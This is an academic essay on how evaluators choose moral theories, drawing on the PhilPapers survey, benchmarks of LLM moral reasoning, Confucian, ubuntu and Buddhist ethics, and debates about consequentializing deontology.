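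Surveys can help an evaluator check a theory's fit. In one well-known case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Act utilitarianism implies that one ought to push him, if there are no further effects to consider. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 56% thought one ought not to push and 22% thought one ought to. That is evidence of poor fit, at least with philosophers' judgements. But many people in slave-owning societies judged slavery acceptable after long reflection, and a theory that condemned it would have fitted their judgements badly. An evaluator who relies heavily on fit may therefore exclude the theories that could correct her own judgements.

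### What professional philosophers support

The same survey is the best available evidence of current support. It was sent to 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries and the rest selected because they publish in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. One question was "Normative ethics: deontology, consequentialism, or virtue ethics?", which 1,741 people answered.

| Answer | Accept or lean towards it, alone or with others | Accept or lean towards it alone |
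|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Other | 18.2% | 33.8% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because people could choose several answers. The larger figure for "other" also includes those who chose more than one family, about 15% of respondents.

All three families have substantial support, and none comes close to a majority. A health minister who hedges against moral error could reasonably conclude that she shouldn't be very confident in any one of them, but not that virtue ethics has a 37% chance of being true. The survey's organisers made no such claim, because they thought it unclear whether philosophers' views tend to converge on the truth. Those who didn't respond may also have different opinions. A city council that wants to represent its residents would need to ask them rather than philosophers.

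The survey is also weak evidence of support for theories that the question didn't name. Particularists think that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. Only 23 respondents, a little over 1%, wrote in particularism as their answer to the normative ethics question. But when another question offered a choice between moral generalism and moral particularism, 34% of the 984 who answered accepted or leaned towards particularism. The questions aren't equivalent, since a virtue ethicist can also be a particularist, but the gap shows how unpopular a view can look when it isn't listed. PhilPapers didn't list care ethics, Rawlsian justice or contractualism as answers to the normative ethics question either, so the results don't show that these have little support.

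### Selection by inheritance

Many evaluators reuse an existing set of theories. This saves work and lets them compare results, but it also repeats the set's omissions. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, for example, took its five theories from *MOREBENCH* partly because they had "been validated for use with LLMs".

To support its choice of five theories, the study mentions that 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote the *MOREBENCH* grading criteria, and that language models in earlier research could follow deontology and utilitarianism when instructed to. The experts' work is a good reason to trust the criteria for each theory, but the earlier research covers only two of the five. Neither shows that these five theories belong together or that a sixth should be left out.

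In the study, a language model then divides 100 points among the five theories on the inherited list for each step of another model's reasoning. If a step says that a man shouldn't risk prison because his sick wife depends on him, a care ethicist would recognise the reasoning, but the points have to go to virtue ethics, utilitarianism or one of the others. Three human annotators agreed fairly well with a sample of these attributions, but they were using the same five theories, so their agreement couldn't reveal that care ethics was missing.

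Even the quality of the original test is open to question. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) examines whether evaluations such as *MOREBENCH* are sensitive enough to the moral reasoning models can already do. It has models write their own grading criteria for 100 of the cases and checks whether these capture the experts' points. Anyone who reuses a set of theories because it is "validated" should therefore find out what the validation tested.

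A theory's prior use can also reflect how well it suits the technology. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* attributes the success of consequentialism in AI research partly to the popularity of utility functions and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. *MOREBENCH* found that models favour Benthamite utilitarianism and Kantian deontology, and suggests that common training methods may be responsible. If later researchers kept only the theories that models handle best, their selection would depend on how the models were trained.

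### Ten candidates and two sets

Suppose an evaluator wants to choose five of ten candidate theories for judging hospital cases. In the table below, 0 means that a theory does badly on a criterion, 1 moderately well and 2 well. The scores are rough judgements, and defenders of the theories could dispute many of them.

| Theory | Distinct | Explains | Determinate | Influential | Fits | Applied | Examiner's total | Committee's total |
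|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | **8** | **7** |
| Kantian deontology | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | **6** | **7** |
| Virtue ethics | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Care ethics | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **7** |
| Rawlsian justice | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | **5** | 5 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **5** | 4 |
| Ross's plural duties | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | **7** |
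| Natural law | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | **7** |
| Divine command | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Egoism | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **7** | 1 |

The table leaves out four criteria. It omits consistency because all ten theories can pass, and added dimension because the score depends on which other theories are in the set. The PhilPapers question covers only three families of theories, and prior use mostly reflects earlier choices.

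The scores for applied relevance concern hospitals. Ross's theory gets 2 because the widely taught principles of biomedical ethics (respect for autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm) work much like his duties. Natural law gets 2 because Catholic hospitals rely on it, for example when deciding whether to give a painkiller that might shorten a patient's life. Divine command theory gets 1 because some patients refuse treatments that they believe God forbids.

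An examiner who tests reasoning needs definite answers, clear grounds and theories she can tell apart, so she counts determinacy twice and adds explanatory power and distinctness. A hospital committee needs considerations that its staff and patients will recognise, so it counts applied relevance twice and adds fit and influence. Ross's theory therefore scores 2 × 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 with the examiner and 2 × 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 with the committee.

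The examiner's five theories are utilitarianism, egoism, Kantian deontology, Rawlsian justice and Scanlonian contractualism. The committee's are utilitarianism, Kantian deontology, care ethics, Ross's plural duties and natural law. Only utilitarianism and Kantian deontology are in both sets, although both evaluators started from the same scores and had sensible reasons for their weightings.

A small change in one score can also change which theories are admitted. Virtue ethics misses the committee's set by one point. A doctor might argue that hospitals apply it whenever they train staff to be honest and compassionate. If the committee then raised the theory's applied score from 1 to 2, virtue ethics would have the highest total, with 8 points. An evaluator can use such a table to show how she made her choice and let others challenge it, but she still has to make the choice herself.

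### The cherry-picking objection

Suppose the nurse counts expected lives when she wants to save the woman, appeals to care when her father needs the ventilator, and quotes Kant when a colleague wants it for his own father. She can give a respectable reason each time and still do whatever she likes. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* reports a related warning from Jakob Stenseke that designers who combine ethical theories in AI systems may pick convenient features from each theory without asking how those features fit into moral reasoning as a whole.

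Peterson (2024), in *Embedding Ethics Into Artificial Intelligence*, calls the usual three theories "perhaps overemphasized" and argues that different theories focus on different aspects of a case, such as norms, results or character. He thinks no aspect is intrinsically more important than the others and no theory should always have priority. On this view, someone who uses several theories is trying to see the whole case.

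A utilitarian would reject the premise because she thinks only results ultimately matter. Peterson's reply therefore works best for people who already accept some form of pluralism.

The reply also doesn't stop the nurse from switching theories whenever it suits her. Preventing that takes a procedural rule that she choose the theories before looking at the cases, apply every theory to every case, and report even the verdicts she dislikes. She should also apply each theory in full, so if she uses utilitarianism, she has to count the grief of the other patient's family as well as her own. Someone who already knows the cases could still cheat by choosing a convenient set of theories. For example, a nurse who expected to choose between her father and a stranger might propose only care ethics and egoism. She is less likely to succeed if she has to publish her criteria and explain why they exclude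 Kantian ethics.

### Criteria that already favour some theories

Requiring theories to be determinate favours those that consist of rules, even though the requirement looks neutral. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* lists precise guidance as a strength of both utilitarianism and deontology, and a lack of specific guidance as a weakness of virtue ethics. Aristotle would not have accepted this as a weakness. He warned against demanding more precision than a subject allows, and thought that people need practical wisdom because rules can't settle every case. Care ethicists have a similar reason for attending to particular relationships. An evaluator who excludes these theories for being indeterminate sides with their opponents before the evaluation begins.

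The same preference can affect how an admitted theory is scored. One of Khan and Prithula's propositions would require a kill switch in every AI system. They find that the switch reflects prudence, responsibility and care, but record only "indirect" support from virtue ethics because it "doesn't prescribe institutional tools like kill switches". Utilitarianism doesn't prescribe kill switches either. A utilitarian supports one because of its expected effects, yet Khan and Prithula record this support as "direct" in the same explanation. Under their own procedure, support that depends on inferring a proposal's effects should normally be indirect. They also treat virtue ethics inconsistently, since they record its support as "direct" for a proposal that companies pay to retrain workers, although it doesn't prescribe retraining funds either.

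Replacing determinacy with another criterion may only change which theories have the advantage. Someone who wants one principle to explain every duty will prefer utilitarianism or Kant to Ross, while someone who cares most about fit with ordinary judgements may prefer Ross, whose list of duties stays close to them.

An evaluator can partly escape the circle by appealing to her purpose to justify a criterion. An examiner needs answers she can grade, so she has a reason to exclude virtue ethics for being indeterminate, even if it's true. She should then say that it didn't suit her test, not that it is a worse theory. A hedger doesn't have this reason, so if she excludes virtue ethics for being indeterminate, she needs an argument that the true moral theory would be determinate, which virtue ethicists deny.

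The evaluator can also repeat the selection without the disputed criterion, determinacy. If she adds up only the scores for distinctness and explanatory power, utilitarianism and Kantian deontology have 4 points each, while virtue ethics, Rawlsian justice, Scanlonian contractualism and egoism have 3 each. Virtue ethics fell behind the other three only because of determinacy, so she has to defend that criterion to anyone who asks why virtue ethics is missing. Care ethics still has only 2 points, and she would have to check whether it deserved its other scores, such as the 1 for distinctness.

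## Traditions outside the usual Western list

None of the evaluation sets described so far, from the textbook three to Khan and Prithula's eleven, includes Confucian, African or Buddhist ethics. The omission does little harm if these traditions only repeat the five usual theories. An evaluator can check by asking whether a tradition leads to a verdict that none of the five supports and, if it doesn't, whether it gives new reasons for a familiar verdict. The answers depend on how she interprets the tradition, and specialists disagree about that.

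### Confucius and the stolen sheep

In the *Analects*, the traditional record of his teachings, Confucius (551–479 BC) says that a son should not expose his father for stealing a sheep. Philosophers have tried to explain the ethics behind such judgements with many Western theories. Slingerland (2001), in *Virtue Ethics, the Analects, and the Problem of Commensurability*, mentions readings based on Kantian deontology and on something like Sartre's existentialism. More recent disputes are mostly about whether Confucian ethics is a kind of virtue ethics, a kind of care ethics or neither.

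Van Norden, in *Virtue Ethics and Consequentialism in Early Chinese Philosophy* (2007), reads Confucian ethics as virtue ethics because it focuses on what sort of person one should be and how one should live. On this reading, the son acts from filial piety, which Connolly, in *Virtues and Roles in Early Confucian Ethics*, describes as an admirable character trait that people cultivate as part of a good life. Van Norden finds that the Confucian and Aristotelian traditions have different conceptions of the good life, the virtues, human nature and moral training, so he doesn't see Confucius as a Chinese Aristotle.

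In *Confucian Role Ethics*, Rosemont and Ames (2016) reject the comparison. Aristotelians can describe a courageous man without mentioning his relations to others. Rosemont and Ames argue that Confucians never describe people this way, because they think a person consists of the roles she lives, such as daughter, teacher and neighbour. Each role carries its own standard, since one can be a good or a bad teacher. Roles are also easier to identify than virtues. A stranger who does something risky may be brave, foolhardy or just thoughtless, but we know who our mother is even when she behaves badly. The son therefore protects his father because he is this man's son, rather than because he has a trait that an orphan could also have.

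One difficulty for role ethics is that people can fill their roles badly. If being a good son means acting like other sons, a boy from a family of thieves should probably learn to steal. *Role Ethics and Criticism*, a post on a Chinese philosophy blog, asks whether role ethics gives us enough basis to criticise how people live their roles, as the *Analects* does. Rosemont and Ames can answer that we should follow exemplary people, not average ones. But they then need to explain what makes someone exemplary, and the natural answers, such as kindness and honesty, sound like virtues.

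Cokelet argues that if Rosemont and Ames only wanted philosophers to discuss family and roles more, they would be pointing to "a dusty and neglected room in the house of western theory". He recognises that they also claim that Western ethics rests on a false view of the individual self. Role ethics is a separate family of ethical theories only if that claim, or something like it, is true, because a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist can accept that people have important roles.

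Li (1994), in *The Confucian Concept of Jen and the Feminist Ethics of Care*, argues that Confucian ethics is a care ethics. *Jen*, now usually spelled *ren*, is the central Confucian ideal, and its many translations include benevolence, kindness and compassion. Li points out that nobody can have any of these qualities without caring about others. He adds that Confucians, like care ethicists, don't rely on general principles. For example, Mencius, the most important early Confucian after Confucius, told of a son whose father always asked after dinner whether any food was left for the family. The son always said yes, even when there was none, because the answer pleased his father. Li also argues that both approaches allow us to care more for those close to us, which he thinks justifies helping one's father before a stranger when both are in need.

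Star (2002), in *Do Confucians Really Care?*, replies that these similarities are superficial. Care ethicists attend to the needs of particular people, which may be unusual and have little to do with their roles, whereas Confucians see people through roles and shared ideas of virtue. Star cites the anthropologist Margery Wolf, who found that women in rural China often worked around the formal roles to meet needs that men overlooked or couldn't deal with. He classes Confucian ethics as a role-focused virtue ethics. Herr, in *Is Confucianism Compatible with Care Ethics?*, finds the claimed affinity surprising because Confucianism played a central part in subjugating women for over two thousand years. Li blames later thinkers for this, above all Tung Chung-shu in the second century BC, who taught that husbands should dominate their wives as heaven dominates earth.

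The ventilator case helps show what difference the classification makes. If the nurse puts her father first, as Li's account allows, she departs from the utilitarian verdict, but a care ethicist might agree with her. Now suppose her father left when she was two and she hasn't seen him since. A care ethicist would find hardly any relationship to protect, but on the role reading she probably still owes him something, as his daughter, that she doesn't owe the other patient. She is also a nurse, though, and that role may conflict with her role as a daughter. Li describes a similar conflict, in which a man's ruler calls him to defend the country while his ageing parents need him at home, and says that Confucians have no general rule for resolving it.

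If Rosemont and Ames are right, Confucian ethics offers new grounds for moral judgments and sometimes a new verdict. On Li's view, it adds much less to a set that already contains care ethics, though still a good deal to the three standard textbook theories.

"Confucian ethics" is a better label than "Chinese ethics", which would also cover rivals of the early Confucians such as Mo Tzu. He told people to regard other people's families as their own, and argued that this would bring the most benefit to the world. Van Norden classes his school as consequentialist, and Mo Tzu would presumably have given the ventilator to the woman.

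### Metz's principle of communal relationship

African ethics covers many peoples and languages, but much of the philosophical literature in English concerns *ubuntu*, a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa that means roughly "humanness". People often explain it with the maxim "a person is a person through other persons", which is too vague to determine whether an act is right. Thaddeus Metz tried to turn it into a precise principle in "Toward an African Moral Theory" (2007). *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (Ukpokolo 2017) includes a revised edition.

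Metz tests possible principles against twelve moral judgements. Six are about equally common in Africa and the West, such as the judgements that it is wrong to deceive people or to kill innocent people for money. He thinks the other six are more common in sub-Saharan Africa. They include the judgements that it is wrong to make policy by majority vote instead of seeking consensus, to put retribution before reconciliation, and to fail to marry and have children. Other considerations can outweigh any of the twelve.

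Metz finds six interpretations of *ubuntu* in the literature, and several resemble theories on the usual list. One requires respect for human dignity. If dignity means the capacity for free choice, as it does for Kant, this can't easily explain a duty to reconcile or to have children. Another requires us to promote other people's well-being, but it doesn't easily rule out secret theft for the greater good. A third, probably the most common, requires us to realise our own nature through relationships with others. Metz objects that this makes the helper's self-realisation the basic reason for helping someone, rather than the good of the person she helps.

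He prefers an interpretation that he draws from Archbishop Desmond Tutu, on which right actions produce harmony and reduce discord. Harmony has two parts:

- **Shared identity.** People think of themselves as "we", accept one another as members, have common ends and coordinate their actions to achieve them.
- **Good-will, or solidarity.** People wish each other well, help each other for the other's sake, and are glad when the other benefits.

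Under the 2007 version of Metz's principle, an action is right insofar as it promotes shared identity based on good-will, and wrong insofar as it fails to do so and encourages division and ill-will. Neither shared identity nor good-will is enough alone. Metz notes that the members of the party that enforced apartheid shared an identity. He also imagines two strangers in separate rooms who keep pressing buttons that benefit each other. They show good-will but have no sense of doing anything together.

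A town's leaders might make it more united by framing an unpopular man for a crime, so a theory that only promotes harmony could recommend this. Metz saw that his principle needed restrictions, and in *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022) he proposes that an act is right if and only if it respects individuals for their capacity to take part in harmonious relationships. The unpopular man has this capacity too, so the leaders may not frame him to bring the others together.

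Suppose a new government must decide what to do about police officers who tortured prisoners under a dictatorship. It has three options, and we can measure each by the total well-being it would produce.

| Policy | Total well-being | Who would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Try the officers and punish them in proportion to their crimes | 60 | Kant |
| Make them pay into a fund that compensates victims, with no contact | 80 | A utilitarian |
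| Hold hearings where officers confess, answer victims' questions and help rebuild their homes | 75 | Metz |

The utilitarian chooses the fund because it produces the most total well-being. Kant thought wrongdoers deserve punishment regardless of the good that sparing them would do, and even argued that a society about to dissolve should first execute the last murderer in its prisons. On Metz's view, the fund leaves officers and victims as strangers, like the people pressing buttons, while the hearings give them a chance to build a decent relationship.

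If the hearings scored 85, the utilitarian would choose them too, but she would still value reconciliation only for the well-being it produces. Metz doesn't say exactly how much well-being a government should give up for better relationships. But if the hearings harmed victims so badly that the total fell to 20, insisting on them would hardly show good-will, so he could oppose them too.

A care ethicist might also favour the hearings, but Metz distinguishes his view from that of care ethicists who give moral status only to existing relationships. The officers and their victims have no caring relationship to preserve, but they may be capable of a better one.

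Critics question how African Metz's theory is. Oyowe thinks it comes dangerously close to the liberal tradition. Metz deliberately avoids basing it on God or ancestors, but *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory* stresses how deeply African moral life depends on religious and metaphysical beliefs. *How not to ground an African moral theory* argues that Metz himself relies on metaphysics when he derives people's moral status from their properties, and asks whether he is rejecting only African metaphysics.

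Metz has a partial answer. He was looking for a principle that Africans would have good reason to accept, given their other moral judgements, and never claimed to report what most of them believe. An evaluator can therefore use his theory to find objections to a sentencing policy, but if she wants to represent South Africans' views, she still needs to ask them what they think.

In *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, Molefe makes a different objection, which would apply even if every African accepted the theory. If I help my father because our relationship is valuable, I don't seem to value him for his own sake. The 2022 version may partly meet this objection because it requires respect for individuals, although it still bases that respect on their capacity for relationships.

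### Three readings of Buddhist ethics

In the *Skill in Means Sutra*, a Buddhist scripture, a ship's captain learns that a robber on board plans to kill 500 merchants. If the captain warns the merchants, they will kill the robber in anger and suffer for it in later lives. So he kills the robber himself, out of compassion for everyone on board, including the robber, who would otherwise spend a very long time in hell for the murders.

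Charles Goodman, in *Consequences of Compassion* (2009), gives a consequentialist reading of Buddhist ethics. This reading fits the case of the captain, who breaks the rule against killing to prevent far more suffering. Goodman also draws on Śāntideva, an Indian monk of about the eighth century. Śāntideva argued that because no lasting self owns a pain, we have no good reason to care about our own pain more than anyone else's, and should prevent suffering simply because it is suffering.

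Damien Keown, in *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics* (1992), compares Buddhist ethics with Aristotle's. He thinks nirvana has much the same place in Buddhism as a flourishing life has in Aristotle, and that virtue is part of this goal and not just a way to reach it. On this reading, the captain's compassion is essential to making his act right. If he had killed the robber out of hatred, he would have acted wrongly, even though the same people would have survived.

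Charles Hallisey doubts that Theravāda Buddhism, the tradition common in Sri Lanka and much of South-East Asia, has a single ethical theory. In "Ethical Particularism in Theravāda Buddhism" (1996), he argues that Theravāda Buddhists reasoned about morality in several ways, and he compares their approach to Ross's. One of their best-known scriptures lists many good things, such as supporting one's parents and being generous, without deriving them all from one principle.

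Goodman and Hallisey may disagree partly because they draw on different Buddhist traditions. Goodman's strongest evidence comes from Mahāyāna texts, which praise people who postpone their own release to help others, while Hallisey writes about Theravāda. An evaluator who treats Buddhism as a single theory has to ignore at least one of them.

In the ventilator case, a Buddhist of Goodman's kind would probably choose the woman, as a utilitarian would, but partly on the grounds that there is no lasting self, which utilitarians don't usually claim. Differences in verdict are easier to find in cases about feelings. Suppose a surgeon operates while drunk, the patient dies, and his widow is angry. Aristotle thought that a good person gets angry with the right people to the right degree, so her anger may be appropriate. Śāntideva pointed out that we don't get angry with our own bile when it makes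 us ill, and thought that people who harm us are driven by causes too. He would urge the widow to let her anger go. A utilitarian would judge her anger by its likely effects. An evaluator whose cases all concern actions and policies could miss this disagreement.

### Maturity, universality and one-line summaries

A designer might leave out all three traditions because they are not "mature" enough. This objection has some force against Metz's theory. In the revised edition of his paper, he lists several questions the theory still has to answer, such as whether one should promote harmony in one's own family at the expense of greater harmony elsewhere. He thinks that until it answers them, comparing it with long-established Western theories would be difficult and perhaps unfair. The journal *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* has since devoted a special issue to his 2022 book. In his reply there,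 Metz notes that the six contributions mostly discuss how the theory applies to practical problems.

The objection is much weaker against Confucian and Buddhist ethics. If maturity means age, both are more mature than care ethics, since they are over two thousand years old and it is about forty. If maturity means having a precise criterion of rightness, the designer should also exclude Ross's theory and most forms of virtue ethics. If it means only that English-speaking philosophers have written many articles about a theory, she is measuring how familiar the theory is to them.

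Rosemont and Ames describe how using a Western theory as the template can distort comparisons. The other tradition will always seem incomplete. Scholars who compare Confucius with Aristotle often conclude that something is missing in Confucius, but hardly anyone complains that Aristotle lacks a concept of the sage or neglects the importance of ritual for a good life.

A designer could also object that these traditions aren't universal. Not everyone accepts them, but the same is true of all five usual theories. Whether a tradition applies to everyone depends on what it claims. Mencius thought that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel compassion, and Śāntideva's argument concerns all suffering. Rawls's two principles have a much narrower scope, yet few people would exclude them for that. A duty to marry and have children is harder to defend as universal, but an evaluator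 can reject that duty and still take Metz's principle seriously.

Adding these traditions carelessly can also misrepresent them. If a designer reduces Confucianism to the question "Does the policy preserve social harmony?", a policy of silencing critics might pass. But Confucius thought that even a son may gently criticize his parents, and he judged rulers by how well they cared for their people. If she then reduces Ubuntu to "Does the policy promote harmony?", the two entries will look like duplicates, because her summaries leave out the Confucian duties to particular people and Metz's requirement of good-will.

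A longer description can distort a tradition too. Ames, in *Confucian Role Ethics* (2011), complains that commentators impose Western categories on Confucian texts and turn them into a subcategory of virtue ethics. Rosemont and Ames say they offer a vision of human flourishing, not another moral theory. They see frequent appeals to rules as a sign that a community has already failed. A form that records only whether an act is required, permitted or forbidden leaves out much of what they care about.

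Van Norden answers that every interpretation beyond a bare paraphrase uses concepts that the original author didn't have. He thinks we should judge an interpretation by how well it fits the text, and that critics should support their objections with passages from it. This seems right, but the evaluator should still name the version she uses, such as "Confucian role ethics, as Rosemont and Ames describe it", just as *MOREBENCH* specifies Scanlonian contractualism. She should also ask specialists to reason through her cases before she assigns scores. If they disagree about the nurse's duty to the father who left, she should record the disagreement.

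## Whether the theories are distinct in principle

Li and Star disagreed about whether Confucian ethics is a care ethics under another name. The same doubt can arise about theories that textbooks list separately. Some philosophers think we can rewrite any plausible theory as a form of consequentialism. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of Kant's and Scanlon's theories agree with rule consequentialism. Martha Nussbaum doubts that virtue ethics is a single kind of theory. If they are right, a set with five names may contain fewer than five distinct theories.

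Two theories can overlap in their verdicts, their grounds or both. They are extensionally equivalent if they give the same verdict in every possible case, whatever their grounds. This is much stronger than agreement on every case an evaluator has tried, because the theories might still differ on an untried case.

### Factors, foundations and focal points

In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) objects to textbooks that give utilitarianism, contractarianism and virtue theory a chapter each and present them as rivals. He thinks they answer different questions, so someone could in principle accept all three.

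Suppose a woman is drowning and I can save her by rowing out in a boat. Her survival counts in favour of doing so. If I have to steal the boat, the owner's rights count against it. If the woman is my wife, I may have a special obligation to her. Kagan calls such considerations normative factors, and he thinks together they make an act right or wrong. He sorts them into good results, general constraints (such as not harming people), special obligations (such as keeping promises), and options, which allow us to refuse a large sacrifice even when making it would do more good.

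A foundational theory explains why the factors matter. A rule consequentialist thinks promises matter because things go best when people follow a rule of keeping them. A contractarian thinks they matter because rational bargainers would agree to such a rule. The two could have the same list of factors. People can also share a foundation and disagree about the factors. Most contractarians expect the bargainers to choose constraints against harming people, but the economist John Harsanyi argued that choosers with an equal chance of being anyone would maximise average well-being.

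Kagan's third component is the focal point, the thing a theory evaluates first. It may be acts, rules, motives, character traits or institutions. An act consequentialist judges an act directly by its results. A motive consequentialist works out which motives would have the best results, and then asks whether someone with those motives would do the act. Kagan thinks virtue theorists share the claim that virtues are the right focal point.

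The table applies his distinctions to five theories. The classification is rough, and defenders of each theory could dispute it.

| Theory | Factors | Foundation | Focal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Well-being only | Left open | Acts |
| Rule utilitarianism | Promises, harm and whatever else the best rules mention | The results of everyone accepting the rules | Rules |
| Scanlon's contractualism | Whatever the principles mention | Nobody could reasonably reject the principles | Principles |
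| Aristotelian virtue ethics | Whatever a virtuous person would respond to | A flourishing human life | Character traits |
| Ross's plural duties | Promises, repairing wrongs, harm, doing good and others | None | Acts |

Rule utilitarianism and Ross's theory have similar factors, although most textbooks put them in opposing families. In Smart's island case, the rule utilitarian and Ross could both tell the survivor to give the dying man's money to the jockey club because the survivor promised to. Kagan therefore counts rule utilitarians as deontologists about factors and consequentialists about foundations. An evaluator who picked these two theories to represent opposite sides might find that they rarely disagree.

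Utilitarianism and contractarianism can be compatible because one is mainly about factors and the other about foundations. Harsanyi, for example, was both a utilitarian and a kind of contractarian. Kagan admits that the views people actually hold are almost never compatible in this way. Scanlon doesn't allow small complaints to add up, so his principles can't support all of Bentham's verdicts. Scanlonian contractualism is therefore a rival to utilitarianism, even though contractarianism in general may not be. This is another reason to choose specific versions of theories rather than whole families.

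### Turning a theory into a form of consequentialism

To consequentialize a theory is to build a consequentialist theory with the same verdicts. James Dreier described how to do this in 1993, and Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that it works for any plausible theory. Philosophers usually do it to keep the attractive idea that it can't be wrong to bring about the outcome one ought to prefer, without accepting Bentham's conclusion that we may torture an innocent person for slightly more pleasure overall.

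The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of a divine command theory on which God wants us to keep the Ten Commandments. A consequentialist can reach the same verdicts by ranking any outcome in which the agent breaks a commandment below any outcome in which she doesn't. Lying is still wrong on the consequentialist version, but because of how its outcome ranks.

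A duty not to kill is harder to copy. Suppose Leo is about to murder two people, and Mara can stop him only by killing an innocent bystander. Most deontologists think she must not do it. A consequentialist who wants the same verdict could proceed as follows:

1. Take the verdict that Mara must not kill the bystander.
2. Find the feature of the act that explains it, which is that Mara would be killing someone.
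3. Count the act as part of its own outcome. An outcome in this sense is the whole world as it would be if Mara acted that way, and not only what her act causes.
4. Rank outcomes so that killings make them worse.
5. Check whether the outcome at the top is the one the deontologist permits.

The check fails if we just count killings. Suppose each killing lowers the value of an outcome by *k*. The outcome in which Mara kills has a value of −*k*, and the outcome in which Leo kills has −2*k*. Since −*k* is higher than −2*k* for any positive *k*, Mara ought to kill the bystander. Treating killing as a greater evil makes *k* larger, which widens the gap.

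The ranking has to take account of who does the killing.

| Outcome | All killings | Killings by Mara | Killings by Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara kills one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leo kills two | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If we rank the outcomes for Mara by how few people she kills, the one in which Leo kills comes first, and we get the deontologist's verdict that she must not kill. But Leo must not kill anyone either, so if he faced the same choice, the outcome in which Mara kills would have to come first for him. A single ranking can't put each outcome above the other, so the consequentialist needs an agent-relative ranking, one that can differ from person to person.

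Defenders think there is an independent reason for such a ranking, because Mara has a special responsibility for her own actions that she doesn't have for Leo's. Dreier compares this to the way parents may reasonably put their own children's safety ahead of other children's.

Even an agent-relative ranking may need refining. Suppose Mara planted a bomb last week that will kill two people tomorrow, and she can stop it only by killing one person today. If the best outcome is the one with the fewest killings by her, she should kill that person. A deontologist who rejects this verdict needs a ranking that also depends on the time, so that what Mara does now counts for more than the results of what she did last week.

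Some philosophers deny that the ranking has to differ between people. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that value can be the same for everyone and still be consistent with constraints like Mara's. Dougherty (2013), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that deontology has agent-neutral versions. One could hold, for example, that killing a person to prevent two murders is worse from everyone's point of view than the two murders. A stranger who heard about the case would then have to hope that Leo's victims die, which is hard to accept.

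Permissions need a different device. Suppose I have two painkillers. I can take both to relieve my own moderate pain, or give one each to two strangers and relieve the same pain in both of them. Most people think I may do either. Portmore describes a theory with two rankings, one that counts only other people's well-being and one that counts everyone's but multiplies mine by ten. An act is permissible unless some alternative does better on both. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, taking the tablets scores 0 on the first ranking and 10 on the second, while giving them away scores 2 on each. Neither option does better on both rankings, so I may do either. The multiplier of ten is arbitrary, and it makes the theory look designed to fit the answer.

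### Theories that resist conversion

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the method has limits. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, the same for everyone, and that an act is right if and only if its outcome is at the top of those available. He then proves that a theory can take this form if and only if it meets three conditions:

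- **Agent neutrality.** If two people face the same options, the same options are right for both.
- **No moral dilemmas.** A person always has at least one option that is not wrong.
- **Dominance.** If one option is right and another is wrong in the same choice, the wrong one can't become right in any other choice that still includes the right one.

Brown thinks we can't consequentialize Mara's duty because it violates agent neutrality, while Portmore thinks we can. They could agree about everything Mara should do, but they disagree about whether a theory with a different ranking for each person is still a form of consequentialism. Brown thinks it isn't, because consequentialists are supposed to hold that there is one thing, the good, which we all ought to maximise.

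A theory that allows moral dilemmas is another exception. Suppose a nurse has promised the same ventilator to two families, and her theory is that breaking a promise is always wrong. Then she will act wrongly whatever she does. But if we rank a finite number of outcomes from best to worst, at least one has to be at the top, and consequentialism implies that she may choose it. One proposed solution is a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Then every outcome has a better alternative, so every act is wrong. Brown rejects this solution because he thinks a ranking of goodness has to be transitive. Dreier prefers to say that theories with such dilemmas aren't plausible, and so aren't counterexamples to his claim about plausible theories.

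Brown's clearest example concerns dominance. Satisficing utilitarians think an act only needs to be good enough to be right. On the version Brown discusses, an option is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being of the best alternative. A hospital might choose between plans A, B and C on one occasion, and between A, B and D on another.

| Plan | Well-being | Choice between A, B and C | Choice between A, B and D |
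|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Right | Right |
| B | 80 | Wrong | Right |
| C | 120 | Right | Not available |
| D | 60 | Not available | Wrong |

When C is available, a plan needs at least 96 points to be right, so A is right and B is wrong. Without C, the best plan has 100 points and B is just good enough, so both A and B are right. No fixed ranking can reproduce both verdicts, because A would have to rank above B in the first choice and tie with it in the second, although neither plan has changed.

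Most people would call satisficing utilitarianism a consequentialist theory, since only well-being matters in it. Brown's result is therefore a poor guide to which theories count as consequentialist. It does show that consequentialism in his sense excludes some views. He welcomes this, because a theory compatible with everything would be empty.

Hurley (2022) argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* that even standard Kantian and Aristotelian theories resist conversion into consequentialist form. In his view, the consequentialist either leaves out something that matters to these theories, and so gets different verdicts, or includes it and no longer has a substantive form of consequentialism.

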